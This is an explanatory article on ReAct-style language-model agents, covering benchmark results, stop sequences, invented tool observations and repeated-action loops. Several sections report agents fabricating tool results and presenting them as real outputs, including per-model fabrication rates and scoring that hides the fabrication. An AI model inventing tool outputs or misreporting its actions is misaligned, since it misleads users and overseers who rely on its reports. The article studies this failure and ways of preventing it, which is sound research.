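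The evidence that thoughts help is stronger than the evidence for the 71% figure. Even ReAct's worst result was better than Act's best. Adding thoughts raised the success rate in all six matched comparisons, with relative gains of 33% to 90% and an average gain of 62%. But on tasks that required two objects, the best scores with and without thoughts were both 41%.

In one game, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. Without thoughts, it picked up a knife, walked to another countertop and tried to use the sink from there. The game returned a message that nothing happened, and the agent never recovered. With ReAct, the model picked up the knife and wrote that it now had to go to the sink. It then went there, cleaned the knife and finished the task.

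The *Inner Monologue*-style agent failed the same game in a different way. Its examples limited the thoughts to the overall goal and the current step. The model wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, picked one up and put it straight on the countertop, as though it were already clean. A poorly worded thought seems able to mislead the model about as easily as a good one can help it.

This is weaker evidence about *Inner Monologue* itself, because Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of its style for a text game in which every agent already received a reply after each command. The original system's main contribution was giving a robot's planner such replies.

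A false thought could also ruin a run, as happened in a game about finding a keychain. When Yao and colleagues reran the game with a person removing the false sentence and adding hints to a later thought, the agent succeeded. One edited run is not enough to establish how often this would work, but it shows that text with no direct effect on the game can change the outcome. It is less certain how much of ReAct's advantage comes from the reasoning in its thoughts. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati later re-examined that question in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025).

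WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. Each task describes something to buy, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement, while the average score gives partial credit. Yao and colleagues tested the agents on 500 tasks, with one example in the prompt.

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
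|---|---|---|
| Act | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Thoughts raised the success rate by about ten points but the average score by only about four, probably because Act often bought roughly the right product but missed a detail. The human experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often than the agents did.

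When the task was to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50, Act chose the first search result, a strawberry banana product that cost $85. ReAct compared three results in a thought and opened the most promising one. It then wrote in a thought that the 6-pack looked good to buy, but it clicked on the correct 16-pack and got full marks. A thought makes some actions more likely, but the model can still choose an action that contradicts it.

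### The same method on an instruction-tuned model

The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 beat PaLM-540B on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, but the comparison is more mixed with FEVER and WebShop included. The summary in *ReAct Prompting* covers all four tasks:

| Task | PaLM-540B | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| FEVER | 62.2% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| WebShop | 40% | 35.8% |

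The second model appears there as "davinci-002", but the code requests text-davinci-002. Its HotpotQA score is 30.4% here and 30.8% in the paper, a difference of two questions out of 500. PaLM's HotpotQA score is higher than the 27.4% in the main results because it comes from this smaller sample.

PaLM and text-davinci-002 each did better on two tasks. The HotpotQA gap, five questions out of 500, is too small to be meaningful. On ALFWorld, text-davinci-002 solved ten more of the 134 games, even with the prompt that had worked best for PaLM. The largest gap was on FEVER, where PaLM got 41 more of the 500 claims right. These results give little reason to think that instruction tuning made models better at ReAct in general. At least with a good prompt and a harness that controlled the format, a large base model could do about as well as an instruction-tuned one.

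### The need for a large model

Model size seems to have mattered more. Yao and colleagues also ran the direct, chain-of-thought, Act and ReAct prompts on versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of the four methods at both sizes. They suggest this is because it is difficult to learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples.

This explanation makes sense because ReAct is harder for the model than answering directly, which only requires recalling a fact. With ReAct, the model has to learn the format from the prompt, choose useful page titles and work out from each result what to search for next, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the rest of the run. Even with the 540-billion-parameter model, ReAct had overtaken only Act on this dataset.

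The smaller models could not learn to work this way from six examples in a prompt, but after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods.

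## Invented tool results and the stop sequence

When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM models on successful trajectories, they trained them to write the observations as well as the thoughts and actions. A base model with a few-shot prompt can also write observations, because the Wikipedia results in its worked examples are part of the pattern it continues. If nothing stops generation after an action, the model can write a search command, make up the result and answer the question from it without any search taking place.

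### Predicting the tool's reply

The chain rule explains why this happens. Let q stand for the prompt, including the question, and let t, a and o stand for thoughts, actions and observations. The model's probability for the rest of the Marrowford Bridge transcript is then

p(t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂, a₂ | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(a₁ | q, t₁) × p(o₁ | q, t₁, a₁) × p(t₂ | q, t₁, a₁, o₁) × p(a₂ | q, t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂)

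The agent needs the factors for the thoughts and actions. The factor for o₁ is a forecast of what Wikipedia will return, which the harness doesn't need because it can run the search. But the model calculates this factor like the others, one token at a time, and predicts the next token after an action as it does anywhere else in the text.

Suppose the model has just written "Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge]". In every worked example, the line after a search starts with "Observation", so the model will almost certainly write that label next. The content of the search result is much harder to predict. The probabilities below are made up.

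| Text so far ends with | Most probable continuation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Search[Marrowford Bridge] | a new line with "Observation 1:" | 0.94 |
| Observation 1: | Marrowford Bridge is a | 0.70 |
| Marrowford Bridge is a | suspension bridge | 0.15 |
| It opened in | 1932 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely candidate even when its probability is only 0.02. If that candidate is the year 1932, the finished observation contains 1932 and doesn't show that many other years were almost as likely. The next thought will very probably be that the answer is 1932, because the model continues from an invented observation as it would from a real one. Invented observations therefore tend to have the right format and a convincing style, but their facts are only as reliable as the model's memory.

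*GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them*, a blog post on vgel.me, directly measures such a forecast. It gives GPT-3 a Python tool through LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, and asks for the tenth Fibonacci number. GPT-3 writes the call fibonacci(10). The post then fills in the observation by hand and reports the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the observation's first token. GPT-3 gave 99.65% to "55", the correct answer. The post does not give the exact version of GPT-3, so the model may have been tuned.

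The tenth Fibonacci number is easy to predict because it appears in many texts. GPT-3 guessed poorly at large multiplications, which appear in far fewer. Asked without a calculator tool for the floor area of a room measuring 1,065 by 88,675 metres, it gave an answer about ten times too large. Invented results can therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on how well the training text covers the subject, and they look the same either way.

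### Three ways to run past an action

Without anything to halt it, a model might continue the Marrowford Bridge transcript like this:

```
Thought 1: I need to search Marrowford Bridge and find the year it opened.
Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge]
Observation 1: Marrowford Bridge is a suspension bridge over the River Ell. It opened in 1932.
Thought 2: Marrowford Bridge opened in 1932, so the answer is 1932.
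Action 2: Finish[1932]
Question: Which river does the Tarn Viaduct cross?
Thought 1: I need to search Tarn Viaduct and find the river it crosses.
```

In the most familiar version of the failure, the model writes the tool's reply itself. A user of the agent library LlamaIndex reported a clear case, involving a function they had written to pick a video game at random from a list of two, *Final Fantasy* and *Call of Duty*. The agent called the function with the description "racing", and the transcript then showed the observation "Forza Horizon". The function could never have returned that, but *Forza Horizon* is a racing game, so its name was likely to follow a request for one.

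This user could spot the invented result because the function had only two possible outputs. In LlamaIndex's *It claims to use GetDate but it's lying*, another user reports putting a debugging message inside a date function. The message never appeared, although the transcript showed a call to the function and a result. When the tool is a search engine or a database, a reader of the transcript would usually have no such clue.

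A model can also skip the observation and go straight from the action to a final answer. This is less likely, though still possible, for a base model whose examples always have an observation after a search. It is particularly harmful when the harness checks for a final answer before it checks for an action, because the harness then ends the task without running the action.

In the last two lines of the example, the model goes on to write a new question. A few-shot prompt is a list of solved questions, so another question naturally follows an answer. GPT-3 similarly followed a request to explain the Moon landing with more requests of the same kind. If the harness reads only the first action, the extra text does little more than waste tokens.

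Some harnesses read the last line instead. LangChain's early ReAct agent split the model's text into lines and looked for an action in the final one. This works well when generation ends right after the action. If generation continues, the model could invent tool results and end with a "Finish" based on them, which the harness would treat as a completed task.

### Halting at the label

The usual remedy is a stop sequence. On the Marrowford Bridge question it works as follows:

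1. The harness sends the transcript up to "Thought 1:", and tells the model's server to stop at a new line that begins "Observation 1:".
2. The model writes its thought and "Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge]". It then starts a new line and writes "Observation 1:".
3. The server, which has been checking the text as it grows, finds the stop sequence. It ends generation and returns only the text before the label.
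4. The harness reads the action and runs the search.
5. The harness puts the label back and pastes Wikipedia's reply after it. According to the reply, the bridge opened in 1874.
6. The harness adds "Thought 2:" and calls the model again.

On the second call, the model receives a transcript in which the harness has put the right year where the model would have put a guess. The observation is in the usual place and format, and the model has no separate channel for tool output.

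The stop sequence relies on the same tendency that leads a model to invent tool results. A model that has learned the format will almost certainly write "Observation" after an action, and the harness uses that word as the signal that the action is complete. The signal appears more reliably as the model gets better at imitating whole transcripts.

Yao's code for HotpotQA also has a 100-token limit, which stops the model if it never writes the label. For ALFWorld, the stop sequence is a new line, so the model stops before it can write a reply, an early answer or a new task.

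Stopping at a new line works only if every action fits on one line. In the Fibonacci example, GPT-3 wrote a seven-line Python function, which this rule would have cut off after "def fibonacci(n):". Stopping at the observation label lets an action span any number of lines, which is presumably why general-purpose libraries preferred it.

### LangChain and Self-Ask

LangChain's early agent code uses two stop sequences, "Observation:" at the start of a new line and the same label indented by a tab. The code allows up to 15 steps by default.

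The stop sequence mattered even more with LangChain's standard prompt, which vgel.me reproduces. It has no worked examples, only an instruction to "use the following format" and a list: a question, a thought, an action, the action's input, an observation and a final answer, with a note that the middle steps can repeat. Read literally, this is an instruction to write the entire transcript, including the tool's replies, so an instruction-tuned model could invent an observation by following the prompt.

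LangChain still keeps this stop sequence in the part of its library that it now calls "classic", as Supermodel's code reference for *_stop()* shows.

The role of the stop sequence is particularly clear in Self-Ask, a related design from the same month as ReAct, in which the model breaks a hard question into easier ones. The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* quotes Ofir Press, who announced Self-Ask on 4 October 2022, as saying that the prompt has the model "ask and answer simpler subquestions" and makes it easy to add Google Search.

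One worked example in a copy of the Self-Ask prompt on Hugging Face is about the directors of two films. The line "Follow up: Where is Martin Campbell from?" is followed by "Intermediate answer: New Zealand", and the example ends with "So the final answer is: No". In plain Self-Ask, the model writes all of this from memory, including the intermediate answers.

To add a search engine, the harness stops the model at "Intermediate answer:" and fills in the line itself. Hugging Face's *Self-Ask*, an adaptation for a small library called MiniChain, does this in a few lines of code:

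1. The model writes until it reaches a new line with "Intermediate answer:".
2. If the text begins with "Follow up:", the harness sends the rest of it to Google.
3. The harness adds "Intermediate answer:" and Google's result to the history, then calls the model again.
4. If the text begins with "So the final answer is:", the harness takes what follows as the answer.

The harness allows three rounds of this. LangChain's own Self-Ask agent treated "Intermediate answer:" as the observation label and pasted the search result after it.

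The same line is thus a legitimate answer in plain Self-Ask and an invented tool result in the version with Google, even if the prompt and model are identical. The difference is whether the model or Google was supposed to supply the line, and only the harness specifies that.

### When the stop sequence fails

A stop sequence matches an exact string, so a small change in wording can defeat it. If the model writes "Result:" or a lowercase "observation 1:", generation continues. LangChain's chat agent stopped at "Observation:" anywhere in the text, as Supermodel shows, while its ReAct agent stopped only when the label began a line. The chat agent's rule catches more invented results, but it also cuts off a thought that happens to contain the label.

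Yao's numbered labels can also fail to stop the model. Suppose that on step 2 the model writes "Action 2: Finish[1874]" and continues into a new question. The numbering restarts with the new question, so the model's next observation label will be "Observation 1:", but the stop sequence is "Observation 2:". Unless the model ends its text on its own, it will stop only at the 100-token limit. The code would then treat everything after "Action 2:" as the action, including the start of the new question.

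If the model writes an action and then skips straight to an answer, it never writes the observation label, so a stop sequence that relies on that label doesn't trigger. A harness can handle this by stopping generation at the end of the action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action it has not run.

Software that checks for a stop sequence by comparing tokens can miss it even when the model writes exactly the right characters. Suppose the model's vocabulary includes a single token for a closing bracket followed by a new line. After "Search[Marrowford Bridge", the model may write that token and then "Observation". If the stored stop sequence begins with a token for the new line alone, the tokens don't match, but software that compares characters would still find the stop sequence.

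Something similar may have affected an assistant that engineers at the chip maker Infineon use to investigate faulty chips. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, built it with LangChain and tried it with three tuned models. Mixtral handled the standard ReAct prompt correctly, but the two LLaMA 3 models kept generating text past "Observation", which broke the loop. Dobrovsky and colleagues wrote that the cause was "probably" a difference in tokenization. They made another version of the prompt with the label "Response" and had the harness choose the stop sequence to suit the model. They did not test the cause separately, so another difference between the models could be responsible.

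Setting a custom stop sequence can also disable the default one. A GitHub user reported this in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The user wanted generation to end at either "Observation" or the marker that Llama 3 normally writes when its answer is complete. The custom string replaced the default marker instead of adding to it, and the model kept generating after it should have finished. In an agent, this setting would prevent invented observations but make the model more likely to run on after its final answer.

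Other failures are harder to diagnose. *langchain agentexecutor won't use any tools* (linw, 2023), posted in August, describes an agent built on Falcon-40b-instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The agent usually chose the right tool and then made up its output, even though the code set "Observation:" on a new line as the stop sequence. It did this with or without worked examples in the prompt. At a higher temperature, the agent reached the tool in perhaps 5% to 10% of attempts, but these ended with an error message. Nobody posted an answer. The software between LangChain and the model may have ignored the stop sequence, but the report lacks the detail to confirm this.

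If an interface has no stop setting, the harness can let the model finish and cut the text at the first observation label. The result is the same, but the user waits and pays for the discarded text. The harness must cut the text before it looks for a final answer, or an answer based on invented results can still end the task. LangChain's agent for chat models had a switch to turn its stop sequence on or off. In March 2024, mackong (2024), in *langchain[patch]: add stop for various non-openai agents*, added a setting for stop strings to several more of the library's agents.

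A prompt can also ask the model to stop by itself. In *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, Willison has the model write "PAUSE" after each action and then stop until the program calls it again. This suits a chat model, which has learned to end its turn. For a base model, "PAUSE" is just another word in the pattern, and the most likely text after it may well be an observation.

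When a stop fails, an invented observation can remain in the transcript and affect later calls. LangChain's early code saves the model's entire output as the record of each action. If that output contains an invented observation and the parser still finds a valid action, the harness runs the tool and adds the real result after the invented one. The next prompt then contains two observations for one action, and they may contradict each other.

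### What the stop sequence leaves unchanged

A stop sequence ends generation before the model can invent a reply, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities. In the Fibonacci measurement, GPT-3 still gave "55" a probability of 99.65% where LangChain would paste Python's output. If a developer removes the stop sequence, changes the label or switches to a server that ignores the setting, the invented replies can reappear immediately.

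The model can still ignore a real observation supplied by the harness. The vgel.me post describes a test that replaced the Fibonacci result with false values. When the observation was 17, GPT-3 answered 17, although it had given that token a probability of 0.00% as an observation. When the observation was the nonsense word "figwit", GPT-3 answered 55. In both cases, the observation was only one of the things that affected which answer was likely.

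The calculator experiments were similar. GPT-3 accepted one result that was off by one and another that was about 33,000 times too small. But when it was given 1 as the result, it wrote a different wrong answer. No clear threshold separated the two behaviours. GPT-3 accepted 2001, 2002 and 2003 as the floor area but replaced 1999, 2000, 2004 and 2005 with its own numbers.

These observations were all false, so ignoring them was sometimes the better choice. The author also tried a tool that worked correctly but broke its own pattern. "Numby" returned its input unchanged for 1 through 4, but for 5 it returned "5numby". GPT-3 used the tool for each question and answered the first four correctly. On the last one it received "5numby" but answered 5. The earlier questions had become examples in the prompt, and in all of them the answer was the same as the input.

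A model can even give the right answer after a tool call that returned nothing. The post was prompted by an exchange in which GPT-3 appeared to write, run and debug a Fibonacci function. The function returned its result without printing it, so the observation was empty. GPT-3 still gave the correct number, presumably from memory. Anyone who checked only the answer would have thought the Python tool worked.

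### Thirteen models without a stop sequence

These cases are individual reports and small demonstrations, so they don't show how common invented results are. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports rates of invented results for 13 models in a ReAct harness without a stop sequence. All 13 had further training to follow instructions, so none was a base model.

The agents used simulated tools, such as a weather service, a calendar and a set of patient records. The prompt described the tools and showed the format for calling them, but did not list each tool's parameters. The harness searched the model's text for a line beginning "Final Answer:" before it looked for an action. If a completion contained both, the harness took the answer and ended the run without executing the action.

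Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer still presented an action or result as coming from a tool. Empty answers, refusals, placeholders and statements of what the agent planned to do did not count. Ten of the models did 200 tasks each, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini did 50.

The main rates come from a fixed set of rules that rarely flagged a run wrongly but missed about a third of the cases a language-model judge found, so these rates are lower bounds. The last column uses the judge's labels, which Gurram treats as provisional because people have not yet checked them.

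| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by rules | Fabricated, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 8% | 8% |
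| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call, about a third of their total. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and then a final answer in the same completion, and the harness accepted the answer without running the action.

Gurram does not report how many of these completions had an invented observation between the action and the answer. The number matters because a stop at "Observation:" would have caught only the completions that contained that label, not those that went straight from the action to the answer. Gurram suggests stopping after the action, rejecting answers that follow an action the harness has not run, or using a different interface, and expects any of these to remove much of the fabrication. The study includes no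 run of the same harness with a stop sequence, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Models that ran past the action did not always make a false claim. The judge labelled 272 of the 469 proprietary runs without a tool call (58%) as fabricated. Models differed both in how often they ran past an action and in what they wrote when they did. GPT-4o mini made no tool call in 120 runs, and the judge labelled 29 of those as fabricated. DeepSeek-V3 made no tool call in 28 runs, and the judge labelled 24 of those as fabricated.

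The fabrication rates come from an experiment with another purpose. The harness changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong value, such as a different city. This could not have caused a model to run past its first action, because the harness made the change only after the model had finished writing. Gurram also checked the logs separately and found almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fabricated results in 51% of runs both with and without the altered argument.

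The simulated tools are also unlikely to be a cause. Gurram had four OpenAI models do the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools, including a search engine and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with the simulated tools and 11.6% with the real ones, a difference small enough to be chance. One model, GPT-4.1, fabricated noticeably less with real tools. But these tasks were different from those in the main study, and most of the differences between paired runs arose before any tool had returned a result.

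Ordinary scoring could hide almost all of the problem. One common method checks whether an answer shares words with a reference text, so an answer about the weather in Mumbai can match on "Mumbai" even if the agent never looked up the weather. By that measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of the tasks right when nobody had tampered with its tool calls. When Gurram checked which tools had run and whether the values in the answer matched their output, the score fell to 5.6%.

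Fabrication can even look like a strength. In an earlier analysis of the altered arguments, Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly called any tools, so the wrong arguments had almost nothing to affect, and the model appeared to reject 95% of them.

Qwen2.5-14B provides the clearest evidence that the harness matters. It called a tool in 61% of runs in Gurram's ReAct harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model writes each call in a structured format that the server separates from ordinary text. Native function calling changes more than the stopping point, so the missing stop sequence may account for only part of the gap. But a large share of the runs without a tool call resulted from how the harness and the model worked together.

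For the same reason, the range from 0% to 42.5% is only how often these models invented tool results with this prompt, this parser and no stop sequence. It is an even weaker guide to base models, which have not learned to end a turn after a tool call and might run on more often. But a few-shot prompt with an observation after every search would make the label more likely to appear, and an ordinary stop sequence would then end the generation there.

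## Repeating the same action

A stop sequence lets the harness insert a real observation after each action, but the model may then write the same action again. Yao and colleagues called these loops a frequent error specific to ReAct on HotpotQA, but counted them among reasoning errors without giving a separate figure. They suspected that greedy decoding was the cause but did not test another decoding method.

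### Stuck in the kitchen

In one ALFWorld game, the agent without thoughts kept trying to act on a pepper shaker in a sink, although the transcript already showed that the sink did not contain one. Each attempt changed nothing in the game because the object was missing, and the model then wrote another action of the same kind.

The knife game, in which this type of agent tried to clean a knife away from the sink, has a longer loop. After the first failed attempt, the agent went through six commands:

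1. It went to countertop 3.
2. It tried to take a second knife, and nothing happened, presumably because it was still holding the first.
3. It went back to countertop 2, where it had found the first knife.
4. It tried to take the first knife again, and nothing happened.
5. It went to countertop 1.
6. It tried to clean the knife with the sink, and nothing happened.

The agent completes this sequence three times in the transcript that Yao and colleagues printed. The 49-turn limit allows for completing it about seven times.

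Each of these commands would make sense in some other situation. The fourth is an exact copy of the command that picked up the knife earlier. The agent never issues the same command twice in a row, so a harness that only compared each action with the previous one would not detect the loop.

Thoughts did not always prevent loops. The *Inner Monologue*-style agent put the dirty knife on the countertop, then wrote that it needed to put the knife on the countertop. It tried five more times in the printed transcript, writing the same thought before each attempt. Its prompt may have encouraged this by including repeated thoughts in the pattern to continue. In the worked example for cleaning tasks, "First I need to find a lettuce" appears before each of four consecutive commands.

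### Repetition that feeds itself

Language models got stuck in loops before anyone used them as agents. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated passages of up to 200 tokens with the base model GPT-2 Large, 5,000 for each of several decoding methods. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase three or more times in a row.

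| Source of the text | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% |
| People | 0.28% |

They also found that nearly every phrase they tested, including random ones, became more probable each time it appeared.

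Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 made of random tokens. They gave a 750-million-parameter base model each sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy raised the probability of over 90% of the tokens. More copies raised the probabilities further, until they levelled off.

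With repetition, the probability of a sentence rose faster and higher if the sentence was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, so a model using it is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own text.

The training text alone does not obviously explain this, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training set directly repeated the previous one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. When the latest words also appear earlier in the text, it predicts the word that followed them there, which is often correct. Few-shot prompting relies on similar copying, since the model takes its format from the examples. But repetition in the training data may still contribute. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that it correlated strongly with repetitive output, and they greatly reduced the problem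 by limiting the model's attention to repeated words during training.

Repetition could trap an agent, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose the model gives a useless command a probability of 0.40 and the best alternative 0.35. Each failed attempt adds a copy of the command to the transcript, and each copy doubles the command's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else).

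| Copies already in the transcript | Probability of writing the command again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.91 |

Greedy decoding produces the useless command every time. Sampling has a 60% chance of avoiding it on the first step and about a 13% chance of producing it five times in a row. But after four copies, each new step has only a 9% chance of breaking the loop, so randomness helps most before a loop is established.

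This evidence applies to agents only indirectly, because both experiments used models with under a billion parameters and text with no observations between the repetitions. If the game returns "Nothing happens" every time, the transcript still contains a repeated block much like the ones Xu and colleagues created. But a report of failure should also make another attempt less likely, and neither experiment measured which effect is stronger in a model as large as PaLM.

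### An unchanged reply and no example of recovery

An agent can also loop because nothing in its situation changes. When a command fails in a text game, the kitchen stays the same, and repeating the command gets the same reply. The repeat adds only another failure to the prompt, which gives the model little new information if it did not use the first failure to choose a better action.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found some evidence for this using a simulated mechanical puzzle. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, had to move four interlocking parts in the right order, based on a text description of their positions. After a failed move, an accurate description was the same as the one before the move. In some trials, Zenkri and Brock made the simulator randomly report the opposite of what had happened.

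With accurate reports of outcomes, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reported outcomes were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, and it repeated sequences of actions about 26% less often. False reports contain worse information, so the improvement probably came from varying the model's input. But each rate of false reports had only 30 trials, and the false reports may have helped in other ways, so the experiment does not show that fewer loops caused the higher success rate.

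The ALFWorld prompts may also have lacked examples of recovering from a failed command. In the worked example that Yao and colleagues printed for cleaning tasks, the agent finds a lettuce, washes it and puts it on the table. Every command works and the reply "Nothing happens" never appears, so the model had no demonstration of what to do when it got that reply in the knife game.

A lack of recoveries in the prompt's examples cannot fully explain the loops, because they also happened on HotpotQA, where the examples included recoveries from failed searches. Nobody compared otherwise identical prompts with and without recoveries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

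A model may also repeat an action because the right one is hard to predict. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* In an artificial graph-navigation task, when the action that made progress was hard to learn, a model gave relatively more probability to an easy action that went in a circle. The pepper shaker loop could have a similar cause. Trying to take the pepper shaker is an obvious continuation because the task names it, but the model has to guess where else to look for it.

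### Ending a loop

A step limit is the simplest way to end a loop. The seven-step limit on HotpotQA barely reduced the success rate, because agents that were going to succeed had nearly always finished before reaching it.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 places where the code could keep running with no firm limit. In one project, the harness kept asking a model for a plan until it received one it could parse. This loop would never end if the model kept making the same formatting mistake.

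A harness can also check for repeated actions, as in *Focused ReAct* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2024). When the agent repeats an action, the harness prompts the model to answer with the information it has, on the assumption that this is enough. In the paper's example, the agent had to name the community that the architect Howard Van Doren Shaw designed in 1917. The ordinary ReAct agent searched for the correct answer, "Marktown", twice but still failed.

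They tested this on 150 HotpotQA questions:

| Model | ReAct | Focused ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 23.3% |

Focused ReAct also repeats the question at every step, and Li and colleagues did not test this separately from the early stop, so some or all of the improvement may come from the repeated question. The early stop could help only if the agent had already found the answer or could guess it. It would not help in the knife game, where the agent has to clean the knife rather than answer a question.

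Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, start the task again instead. Their rule for ALFWorld detects a loop when the agent takes the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles. It also ends any attempt that goes over 30 actions, which would catch the knife loop even if the first check missed it. The system then works as follows:

1. The model reads the failed trajectory and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
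2. The harness saves this explanation, keeping at most the last three.
3. The harness resets the game.
4. The agent tries again with the saved explanations in its prompt.

Over 12 rounds of attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games. This is not comparable with ReAct's 71%, which came from a single attempt at each game. But Shinn and colleagues also ran a ReAct agent that could restart under the same rule without writing an explanation. It stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished 22 percentage points behind Reflexion. This is good evidence that the explanations helped, beyond the benefit of more attempts. The approach needs a task that can be restarted, which is much harder to arrange in a real kitchen than in a text game.

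A detector that reacts to every repeated action would also interrupt successful attempts. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an ALFWorld agent took the same action in the same situation at least three times in 44 of 134 runs, and 14 of those runs still succeeded. *TIDE* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent then immediately repeats the same cycle of actions. An agent can therefore return to a countertop and try something new without triggering the detector.

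The harness can also leave the agent running and add a warning to the transcript. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses one warning for an action repeated twice in a row and another for a longer repeating pattern, which could cover loops like the one with the knife. A warning changes the model's input, though the model may still repeat the action.

### Preventing a loop

Changing the decoding method can stop some loops from forming. Beam search, which Yao and colleagues suggested, would probably not help much. It develops several candidate texts in parallel and returns the one that is most probable overall. In an agent, a command the model is copying from earlier in the transcript may well be the most probable line as a whole. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, beam search still produced repetitive text in 28.94% of the passages, and wider searches looked less repetitive mainly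 because they produced shorter texts.

Sampling is more promising, but it can also make the model choose a bad action or break the format. Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced looping but did not correct what the model had failed to learn, so its reasoning remained much longer than necessary. They call temperature a stopgap. Shinn and colleagues had a similar result on 100 HotpotQA questions. At a temperature of 0.7, retrying without written explanations solved none of the questions that the ReAct agent had failed the first time, though not all of those failures were loops.

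Training can target repetition directly. In a method called DITTO, Xu and colleagues created text that repeated one sentence many times and trained the model to give each new copy a lower probability than the last. This reduced repetition in Wikipedia-style text and news summaries without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

DITTO was not tested on agents, which sometimes need to repeat an action. For example, a robot that drops a sponge should try to pick it up again. An agent has to learn when another attempt is worthwhile, and a general penalty on repetition does not teach that.

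### Loops in trained agents

Agents built on recent models still repeat themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made an identical tool call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and received the same observation. Qwen3-8B did this in 29.0% of tasks on CodeGym, a set of problems that require many tool calls. When the harness summarized older parts of the transcript to save space, the rate rose to 57.3%. Across the six models compared, runs with loops failed 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for runs without loops.

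Another test used 300 transcripts to compare Qwen3-8B's sampled next actions with and without the record of its most recent call and result. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Self-reinforcement would predict the opposite, that an earlier copy of a call makes repetition more likely. Much of Qwen3-8B's looping with summarized transcripts therefore looks like a result of lost information.

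Missing records do not explain all of the repetition. With summaries, the model repeated a call in about a quarter of runs even though that call was still in its prompt word for word. The experiment removed only one call, so it does not show whether several visible copies would reinforce each other.

Chen and colleagues tested ways to end loops as well as a way to prevent them. One harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, but Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks with the harness and 69.8% without it. Reflexion-style explanations reduced the loop rate only from 57.3% to 55.3%.

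Their method pairs each call the model repeated with the first later action that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer that action in the same situation. This reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average number of steps from 15 to under 5. But its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of its loops were probably a sign that the agent was already failing. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so some of its loops may have been preventing it from finishing.

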